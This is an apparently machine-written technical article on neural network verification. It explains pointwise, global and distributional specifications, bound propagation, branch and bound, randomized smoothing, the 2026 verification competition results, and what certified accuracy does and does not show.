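# Pointwise, global and distributional claims in neural network specifications

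## What a specification says about a network's inputs

A specification for a neural network is a precise requirement on the network's behavior, made up of a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet on those inputs. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove or refute such requirements mathematically, especially for networks in aircraft, vehicles and other settings where a wrong output can cause harm. Two specifications with the same output condition can differ greatly in strength, depending on their scope, which is the range of inputs they cover. A pointwise specification might cover only the close neighborhood of a single photograph, while a global one might cover every image that a camera could produce. A distributional specification attaches probabilities to the inputs and can tolerate failures on a small share of them.

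### Networks as functions

A trained network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. An image, for example, enters as a list of pixel values. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the calculation layer by layer. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

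ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A classifier is a network that outputs a score for each possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. Once training has fixed the weights, the network f always gives the same scores for the same input. Any probability in a claim about f therefore comes from the inputs.

An artificial example is small enough to check by hand. The inputs are single numbers x between 0 and 1. The correct answer is "stop" from 0.6 upwards and "go" below 0.6. The network is right everywhere except in a narrow band from 0.200 to 0.201, where it outputs "stop". A ReLU network can behave in exactly this way. Let s(x) be the score for "stop" minus the score for "go", and let the answer be "stop" whenever s(x) is at least 0:

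s(x) = max(x − 0.6, 0.0005 − |x − 0.2005|)

The term x − 0.6 produces the correct switch at 0.6. The other term has a small triangular peak above 0 over the band and is negative everywhere else. The absolute value and the maximum can both be written with ReLUs, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) and max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. Someone who tried a few dozen inputs would probably think this network was a perfect classifier.

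### Specifications and counterexamples

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, write a requirement as a pair of sets, one of inputs and one of acceptable outputs. The network satisfies the requirement if it maps every input in the input set to an output in the output set. A counterexample is an input in the input set that the network maps to an output outside the output set.

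*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) gives an early list of the types of specification that researchers had used or might use. One is the form familiar from ordinary software, with a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the input and output together: for all x, if P(x) holds then Q(x, f(x)) must hold. Q depends on x because the correct output does, since "stop" is right for 0.7 and wrong for 0.2. The list also includes robustness to small input changes, monotonicity (an applicant with a higher income, all else equal, should not fare worse), fairness, assumptions about the input distribution, and requirements on the larger system around the network, such as a minimum distance between a car and any obstacle.

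The survey also explains why a full statement of correctness is rare. Seshia and colleagues argue that writing a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception is very hard and perhaps impossible. Nobody has a formula, for example, that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. The toy network does have a rule, x ≥ 0.6, that gives the right answer for every input. For image classifiers, researchers usually use conditions that need no such rule, most commonly robustness.

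Verification tools look for a counterexample to a claim. They share a standard query language, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version a formal grammar and meaning. A query describes what a counterexample would look like. To check that the toy network outputs "go" for every x from 0.3 to 0.5, the query specifies an x with 0.3 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 and s(x) ≥ 0. If no such x exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the claim is true; otherwise, the tool returns such an x.

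A counterexample is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the network on it. There is no similarly quick check for a verdict that no counterexample exists. The annual verification competition's rules reflect this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that when two tools give conflicting verdicts, the burden of proof is on the tool that reports a violation. It must supply an input, which the organizers then run. A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150.

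### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier may return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "true" for a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns "true" or "false". Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, also require a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, count a verifier as complete if it returns "true" for every true claim, whatever it returns for false ones.

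Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that tests the hundred inputs 0.005, 0.015, and so on up to 0.995, and approves the network if all the answers are right, always reaches a verdict. It would approve the toy network as correct everywhere, because the band lies between two neighbouring test inputs, 0.195 and 0.205. Szász and colleagues observe that any heuristic search for bad inputs becomes complete in their sense if it returns "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search can be useful for finding faults, but its approval is not a certificate, meaning a proof that a specification holds or a bound on failure with a stated confidence.

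Soundness also depends on which function the proof is about. The f in a specification usually computes with exact real numbers, while a deployed network uses rounded ones. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which, evaluated from left to right, is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They built networks that detect such features of the computer they run on and change their behavior accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. A valid proof about the exact function can therefore fail to describe the running program. A milder form of the problem arises in the competition with borderline counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues evaluate each one in a fixed software environment and require the input to meet the query's constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points, but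 they do not use it to penalize a tool that reported a proof.

### The three scopes as formulas

Let Q(x, f(x)) stand for the output condition, X for the whole input space and x₀ for one chosen input. A pointwise claim has the form

for all x′ in X with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ r: Q(x′, f(x′))

In words, every input within distance r of x₀ meets the condition. The double bars denote a measure of distance, and the inputs within radius r form a norm ball. For single numbers, the ball is an interval. For images, a common measure is the largest change to any one pixel. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) used this measure in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, with a radius of 20 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

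A pointwise claim usually requires local robustness, which means that x′ must receive the same label as x₀. This condition needs no rule for the right answer, because it compares the output at x′ only with the network's own output at x₀. A network can therefore be robust but incorrect, as the toy network is in the ball of radius 0.0005 around 0.2005, where it outputs "stop" everywhere and is wrong at every point. A robustness proof establishes correctness only if the label at the center is right and the right answer stays the same throughout the ball.

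A global claim drops the center and the radius:

for all x in X: Q(x, f(x))

In words, every possible input meets the condition. Some global claims range over pairs instead:

for all x, x′ in X: R(x, x′, f(x), f(x′))

Here R is a condition on two inputs and their outputs, as in global robustness, which compares the outputs for any two nearby inputs. A "for all" claim can also be neither pointwise nor global, since its input set can be any region. For example, the specifications for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that is a standard test case, constrain the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. The resulting regions are much larger than a small ball and much smaller than the full input space.

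A distributional claim replaces "for all" with a probability:

Pr[Q(x, f(x))] ≥ 1 − p, where x is a random input from the distribution D

The claim is that an input drawn at random from D meets the condition with probability at least 1 − p, where p is the highest failure rate allowed. If Q requires the correct label, the probability of failure is what learning theory calls the error of a classifier. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines this error as the probability that the classifier's label differs from the correct one on a random input from D. The distribution is part of the claim, because a failure rate has no definite meaning without one. If D is unknown, samples can support the claim only up to a stated level of confidence.

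Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared robustness at all three scopes and argued for the probabilistic version. Local robustness, they wrote, can be too strict when nobody is attacking the network, because the violating input inside the ball around a chosen input may hardly ever occur. It can also be too weak, because it gives no guarantee for inputs outside the chosen set. They judged global robustness too strong to be practical and expected most real networks to violate it. Their argument assumes that the process generating inputs does not depend on the network's weaknesses, so it no longer applies when someone chooses inputs to cause a failure.

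The scopes can also be nested, with a pointwise claim inside a distributional one. Bastani and colleagues define a network's "adversarial frequency" as the probability that an input drawn from the distribution D is not robust within a given radius.

### Three verdicts on one network

For the toy network, let Q be "the answer is correct". The ball of radius 0.1 around 0.4 runs from 0.3 to 0.5. On that interval, x − 0.6 is at most −0.1, and the tent term is at most 0.0005 − 0.0995 = −0.099. So s(x) stays below 0 and the network outputs "go" throughout the interval, where "go" is the correct answer. These two bounds therefore prove the pointwise claim.

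The global claim that the network is always correct is false. At x = 0.2005 the score s(x) is 0.0005, so the network outputs "stop" where the correct answer is "go".

For the distributional claim, let D be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The band has length 0.001, so an input drawn from D falls in it with probability 0.001, which is the error rate. The claim holds with p = 0.001 and fails for any smaller p.

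| Claim about the toy network | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Correct for all x′ within 0.1 of 0.4 | Holds |
| Correct for all x from 0 to 1 | Fails, for example at 0.2005 |
| Correct with probability at least 0.999 under uniform inputs | Holds |

The verdicts are consistent because each claim requires something different of the same function. The band is outside the ball around 0.4, so it doesn't affect the pointwise claim, but it is still in the input space, which makes the global claim false. Its probability is 0.001, exactly the maximum that the distributional claim allows.

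A single counterexample, however unusual the input, refutes a "for all" claim but not the distributional claim here. The band contains infinitely many counterexamples, and even together they do not refute the claim with p = 0.001. Refuting it would take evidence that the total probability of failure exceeds 0.001.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) took this difference as a reason to estimate the probability of failure. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will probably make some errors, so a search for counterexamples will return "violated" for almost every candidate, good or bad. The probability of a violation still distinguishes a network that fails on one input in ten from one that fails on one in a billion. But it doesn't show where the failures are.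 The error rate would still be 0.001 if the band lay at 0.45, inside the ball that passed.

### Which claims imply which

Global correctness implies the pointwise and distributional claims. If f is correct on all of X, then it is correct on the part of X inside any ball. It is also correct with probability 1 under any distribution D on X, so the distributional claim holds for every D and every p, including p = 0.

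Neither the pointwise nor the distributional claim implies the global one, since the toy network satisfies both but violates the global claim. The two weaker claims also do not imply each other in general. Correctness on the ball from 0.3 to 0.5 covers only a fifth of the probability under uniform inputs, so the error rate could still be as high as 0.8. Conversely, an error rate of 0.001 does not guarantee correctness on every ball. The pointwise claim fails for the ball of radius 0.1 around 0.25, which contains the whole band.

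Even an error rate of exactly 0 does not prove a global claim. Webb and colleagues describe a violation probability of zero as the counterpart of classical verification, which is close but not exact. If the tent in the example is flattened so that it touches 0 only at x = 0.2, the network is wrong at that one number, which has probability 0 under the uniform distribution but is still a counterexample. Requiring a score strictly above 0 for "stop" would correct the answer at 0.2, but it would also change the answer at 0.6, where the score is exactly 0, to "go", which is wrong.

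Pointwise claims can add up to a global one if their balls cover the input space. In the toy problem, five balls of radius 0.1, centered at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, cover it. The number of balls needed grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and covering the space of such images with balls of the same radius, measured by the largest change to any pixel, takes 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

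## How a claim about a ball around one input is proved

The proof for the toy network on the interval from 0.3 to 0.5 needed only the largest values of two terms. Verifiers for real networks use the same idea on a larger scale, called bound propagation. They start from the ball, compute limits on the values in each layer, and check whether the limits on the output rule out a violation. The strongest tools combine this with branch and bound, which divides the ball into pieces when the limits are too loose. Randomized smoothing instead adds random noise to the input many times and derives a radius from how often the answer stays the same.

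### Interval bounds

An example with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output shows how bound propagation works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 1 − h₁ − h₂

The claim is that y > 0.75 whenever x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. These inputs form the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5), where distance is the larger of the changes to x₁ and x₂. In a robustness claim, y would be the score of the network's chosen label minus the score of a rival label, and the threshold would be 0.

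The simplest form of bound propagation tracks the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 also lies between −0.2 and 0.2. ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2. The output is therefore at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6.

This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. It allows h₁ and h₂ to equal 0.2 at the same input, although h₁ reaches 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.4) and h₂ only at (0.6, 0.6). The bound is loose because separate intervals for h₁ and h₂ don't capture their dependence on the same inputs.

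### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps that dependence by bounding each unit with a linear function of the inputs. Many ReLU units need no approximation. These stable units either have an input that stays positive throughout the ball, which they pass on unchanged, or one that stays negative, in which case they output 0. A unit is unstable if its input can take either sign, because its graph then bends within the input's range.

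Linear relaxation encloses the bend between straight lines. If z ranges from l to u, with l below 0 and u above it, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. Both units in the example are unstable, with l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.1. Putting this line in place of each unit gives

y ≥ 1 − [0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1] − [0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1] = 1.3 − x₁

The x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. Since x₁ is at most 0.6, y is at least 0.7.

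Only the upper lines matter here because both units enter y with a minus sign. Where a unit enters with a plus sign, the verifier needs the lower line and must choose α. Any choice is sound, but some give much tighter bounds. According to its developers' description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step optimization also used to train networks.

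The bound of 0.7 still falls short of 0.75. A verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown", because the relaxation allows outputs that the network never produces. For instance, at (0.6, 0.4) the upper line allows h₂ to be 0.1, but its real value is 0.

### Splitting the unstable units

Branch and bound removes this slack by picking an unstable unit and splitting the region into a part where the unit's input is at least 0 and a part where it is at most 0. The unit is linear in each part. The verifier then computes new bounds for each part and splits again only where they are still too weak.

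| Region | Lower bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | 0.7 | Split on x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0.8 | Proved |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | 0.7 | Split on x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.8 | Proved |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 0.8 | Proved |

In the region x₁ ≤ x₂, for example, h₁ is 0 and the line for h₂ gives at most 0.2, so y is at least 0.8 and the region needs no further split. Three final regions cover the ball, and y is at least 0.8 in each, which proves the claim. The bound is exact, since the network outputs 0.8 at (0.6, 0.4). The same point would be a counterexample to the stronger claim y > 0.85. Many tools search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof.

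For ReLU networks, splitting makes the method complete. Once the verifier has split every unstable unit, the network is linear in each remaining piece and the bounds can be exact. But n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

The number of unstable units also depends on how the network is written. The competition benchmark Relusplitter rewrites an existing network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. According to Ladner and colleagues, two tools solved all 120 of its test cases, while the tool in third place overall solved 94. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends partly on the network's internal form, and a failed proof is weak evidence that the network is fragile.

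### What the strongest verifiers could prove in 2026

The 2026 verification competition is the broadest test of these methods. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 claims proved and 1,182 refuted. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 solved. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

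SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much branch and bound adds. It searches for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It proved 544 claims, little more than a quarter of the winner's total, although it also ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

The overall solve rate hides large differences between kinds of network. Results for α,β-CROWN on six of the benchmarks illustrate this:

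| Networks | Inputs covered | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks, about 13,000 parameters | Ranges of five flight variables | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | Changes to between 1 and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | Small balls around test images | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | Balls of radius 1/255 to 8/255 | 38 of 60 |
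| Vision transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Balls of radius 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights or activations | Balls of five radii | 36 of 45, all refuted |

The parameters are the weights and constants fixed by training, and the radii are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. These solve rates do not estimate how often a proof succeeds on an ordinary image, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the cases that a basic method could already prove. For the robustly trained classifiers, they deliberately included cases that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

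VGG16 was the largest network in the competition. The winner proved 15 of the 18 claims about it in under half a minute each and took about 18 minutes for each of the other three. Size alone evidently does not prevent a proof. A small change to the input probably leaves most units stable, even in a large network.

The vision transformers were much harder to verify, although they had fewer than a thousandth as many parameters. Their designers had cut them down to two or three layers, each with three attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the input. The networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 claims undecided.

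Transformers are hard to bound because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. A verifier must then enclose a curved surface between planes, where a ReLU only requires lines around a bend. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) improve these planes. If q and k both range from −1 to 1, their product has two valid upper bounds:

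qk ≤ 1 + q − k

qk ≤ 1 − q + k

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The plane 1 + q − k gives an upper bound of 3 there, while 1 − q + k gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the two bounds swap values. An earlier method always used the same plane. Taking the smaller value at each point would give a tighter bound, but not a linear one. Liu and colleagues express this minimum with a ReLU and then relax the ReLU in the usual way, so a verifier can use a suitable mixture of the planes. On 10 small text classifiers with 140 tasks each, their method was more precise than the earlier one on most tasks, but slower.

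A sound bound can be arbitrarily loose. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, points out that earlier attention verifiers don't guarantee how close their bounds are to the true worst case. A weak result may therefore mean that the model is fragile or only that the bound is loose. Ataei attributes much of the looseness to bounding operations one at a time, which adds up worst cases that need not occur together. The interval bound of 0.6 in the example is loose for the same reason. Ataei instead bounds an attention head's operations jointly. On every head of GPT-2 small, an early language model, this gave a tighter bound than linear relaxation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These results are for single heads, and a proof about the whole model would need bounds through all its layers.

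### Wrong verdicts and rounding

A reported proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one verdict that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect. They counted both false proofs and reported violations without a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 incorrect verdicts, and its developer blamed a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the winner had one.

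The winner, α,β-CROWN, made its error on SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers hide counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. It solved 59 of the 60 instances and got the other wrong. Vibecheck solved 53 and got none wrong.

Such tests are valuable because the organizers usually do not know the right answer in advance, and otherwise detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims, in one to one and a half seconds each. It received full points, although α,β-CROWN could settle only 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave 10 incorrect verdicts on other benchmarks, so its full score here is weak evidence that all 200 claims are true.

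SobolBox shows that a tool can give correct answers without proving them. It samples the input region, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a claim holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. Even so, the organizers credited it with 204 correct approvals and penalized only two of its verdicts. In the longer term, the organizers aim to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

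A correct proof about the exact function may not cover the rounded version that a computer runs. PyRAT's developers describe their verifier as sound for floating-point (rounded) arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. Without such a guarantee, a proof is more likely to carry over to the rounded function if the proved margin is large.

In the worked example, the exact output is at least 0.8 and the claim requires more than 0.75. Rounding errors in the few operations involved are far smaller than this 0.05 margin, so the proof also covers an ordinary single-precision implementation, though a proof with a margin of 0.0000001 might not. For a large network, someone has to bound the accumulated rounding error before relying on the margin, because a tiny rounding difference can cause a large change in behavior. Szász and colleagues built networks that use this effect to mislead verifiers.

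### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only the labels a network outputs, whereas bound propagation needs access to every layer, and its bounds tend to loosen as they pass through the network. Smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing classifier f. For an input x, g returns the label that f is most likely to output when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value in x.

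Let p be the probability that f returns the most common label under this noise. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p is above 1/2, g returns the same label for every input within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

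The formula holds because noise makes the probability p change gradually. When the input moves a short way, its cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. For any classifier f, Φ⁻¹(p) can fall by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. In the example, it starts at 2.33 and can fall by at most 2 per unit. At a distance of 0.5 it is still at least 1.33, so the label keeps a probability of at least 0.91. The value cannot reach 0 until a distance of 1.16, where the label's probability could be as low as 1/2 and another label could be equally likely.

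This ball has a different shape from the balls in the competition. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 1.16 allows one pixel value to change completely but allows very little change if all the values change together. The distance an image moves when every value changes by 1/255 depends on how many values it has. It is about 0.22 for a small CIFAR image with 3,072 values and about 1.52 for an image with 150,528 values. A smoothing radius of 1.16 would therefore cover the per-pixel ball of radius 1/255 for the small image but not for the large one.

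### Why a sampled certificate can hold against an attacker

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it by running f on many noisy copies of x and uses a lower confidence bound in place of p. With a permitted error rate of α = 0.001, the calculated radius is valid with probability at least 99.9%. This α is unrelated to the slopes in linear relaxation.

Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label. The observed share is 0.99, and the lower confidence bound is about 0.987. Using the bound instead of the observed share reduces the radius for σ = 0.5 from 1.16 to about 1.11. If all 10,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.001 to the power 1/10,000, or about 0.9993, and the radius is 1.60, the largest that 10,000 samples can certify at this noise level. Ten times as many samples would raise this limit only to about 1.91.

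The result is still a pointwise claim about every input in the ball, including any that an attacker picks. Chance enters only through the estimate of p at the center. The verifier draws the noise samples independently from a distribution it knows exactly, and an attacker who later picks a point in the ball cannot change those samples. If the lower bound on p is correct, which fails with probability at most 0.001, the theorem covers every point in the ball.

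Testing f on random points in the ball would not give such a guarantee. If f were right on 99% of them, an attacker could use a point from the other 1%. Smoothing avoids this by certifying a different classifier, g, so f may still have counterexamples very close to x.

The certificate does not protect a system that runs f alone. A system that runs g has to approximate the majority vote with a limited number of noisy copies, often about 100, and this approximation has its own small chance of error. The error rate α also applies to each certificate separately, so among 10,000 images certified with α = 0.001, up to 10 certificates would be invalid on average.

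### Recent results with smoothing

Smoothing gives a useful radius only if f can still classify inputs correctly under heavy noise, and ordinary classifiers usually cannot. As *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains, researchers first dealt with this by training classifiers on noisy images. A more convenient solution is to put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The theorem then applies unchanged, with the denoiser and classifier together as f. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are very good denoisers.

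This makes smoothing practical for much larger networks than bound propagation has handled. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a transformer classifier with 305 million for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Together, the two networks are more than 10,000 times the size of the vision transformers in the verification competition.

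A higher noise level σ permits larger radii but makes images harder to recognize, so Sun and colleagues let σ vary between images. The original theorem assumes the same σ everywhere, but they proved that σ only needs to stay constant within the certified ball. A second smoothed network selects σ, with a certificate that the choice does not change nearby. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and each certificate gets half of the permitted error. They also formalized their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

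On ImageNet, their method certified the correct label at radius 1.0 for 48.0% of test images, compared with 41.0% for the best earlier method that adapts the noise to the image. An existing denoiser and classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did better in the same comparison, certifying 52.4% at radius 1.0 and also beating their method at radii 0.5 and 1.5. But it certified nothing at radius 2.0, because the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 samples at that noise level is 1.60. Their method still certified 17.0% of images at radius 2.0, so its advantage is that it gives usable results across a wider range of radii.

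Sampling is slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. Researchers therefore often evaluate on small subsets. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for instance, used 250 images, so few that chance can shift a measured percentage by several points.

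*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification by replacing most of the sampling with a calculation. The method approximates the network near each image by a linear model and works out how noise passes through it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the paper reports that 84.3% of images are classified correctly and certified at radius 0.5 with Laplace noise, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier method using the same kind of noise. Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes, so the figure cannot be compared with the Euclidean results on ImageNet. A standard smoothing certificate requires no assumption about the network and relies only on the count of noisy samples, whereas this method also depends on how closely the linear model matches the network under noise. A confidence bound on the samples does not cover the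 error in that approximation.

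## What certified accuracy says and leaves out

A certificate for one ball covers a single photograph and its close neighbors. To describe a whole network, researchers usually report its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust within a ball of stated radius. This figure is a distributional claim built from pointwise ones. The verifier proves the claim about each ball, but the share of test inputs with such a proof only estimates the share across the distribution they were sampled from.

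### A proved claim inside an estimated one

Let y(x) be the right label for x, and let D be the distribution that produces the inputs. The quantity of interest is the network's robust accuracy at radius r:

Pr[f(x′) = y(x) for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r], where x is a random input from D

The "for all" is inside the probability. An input x is first drawn at random, and the condition must then hold for every x′ near it. An attacker can therefore study x and choose the worst x′ in the ball around it, but cannot choose x itself.

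Katz and colleagues had already suggested the outer part of the nested claim, which is to check robustness at points drawn from a distribution thought to represent the input space. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define the nested claim formally and distinguish the share measured on a test set from the expected share under D. With a sound verifier, the expected share can be well below the robust accuracy but can't exceed it. They also prove that the expected share is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who moves each input by at most r, provided the correct label doesn't change within that distance.

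Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so a network can't score well through robustness alone. A network that labels every image "cat" is robust in every ball, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% because cats are one of ten equally large classes.

### Results for six image classifiers

Konstantin Kaulen, who supplied the six robustly trained classifiers for the 2026 verification competition, had first run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

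| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide seven-layer | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven-layer | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide seven-layer | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven-layer | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
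| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide seven-layer | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Each row describes a different network, so the fall from 66.04% to 35.49% does not show what happens to one network as its balls grow. The networks for the larger radius also have much lower standard accuracy.

A timeout counts as a failure, although the network may be robust at that image. Timeouts should occur only on correctly classified images, because a misclassified image is itself a counterexample. For the first network, the 83.54% then divides into 66.04% with a proof, 6.58% undecided and 10.92% with a counterexample. Its robust accuracy on these images is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, so it could be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy.

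The choice of verifier can affect certified accuracy more than the time limit does. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists two published figures for one earlier CIFAR-10 classifier at radius 2/255. A fast, incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of the images, and a complete one certified 63.24%.

### Sampling error and tuning on the test set

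The test images also stand in for all the images that D could produce. If they are an i.i.d. sample, meaning independent draws from D, the standard error of the first network's certified accuracy is

√(0.6604 × 0.3396 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0047

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 65.1% to 67.0%. Hoeffding's inequality, which Mangal and colleagues cite for this step, avoids the normal approximation and gives a wider interval, from 64.7% to 67.4%.

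This interval estimates the share of new images that α,β-CROWN would certify under the same time limit. Its lower end is also a lower bound on robust accuracy, because timeouts can only make the certified share smaller than the robust share. Its upper end is not an upper bound on robust accuracy, since many of the undecided images could be robust.

The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network. If 100 training settings all had a true certified accuracy of 65.5% and their measured scores varied independently, the best score would be about 66.7% by chance alone. Networks tested on the same images tend to fail on the same ones, so the actual increase would be smaller.

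Choosing settings by their test-set scores is apparently normal in the field. Kaulen and colleagues did so to stay comparable with earlier work, trying 300 settings per method on each main benchmark, but called the practice "clearly problematic". They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At radius 2/255, the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy were worse for every method. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. However, if the networks in the second search had fewer images to train on, that may explain part of the drop.

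The interval is valid only if the held-out images were not used to choose the settings, and the name of the set doesn't show whether they were. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains on the training sets and certifies on the validation sets, which it describes as common practice. Kaulen trained the six competition networks with the same software library as in the tuning study. If their settings also came from a search on the test images, 66.04% is probably a little too high for new images, and the interval doesn't account for that.

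Comparisons of training methods are also affected by the random seed used in training. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with three seeds, the results had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 percentage points. Differences between methods at radius 8/255 are often smaller than this. For example, plain interval-bound training, the oldest method they tested, reached 35.35%, while a recent method that adds adversarial training reached 35.27%. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

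### What a single certificate leaves open

Researchers have the correct labels when they compute certified accuracy, but those labels aren't available when a system is in use. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate only gives a minimum distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently. An input that someone has already tampered with can also have a certificate, as can the toy network's wrong answer at 0.2005.

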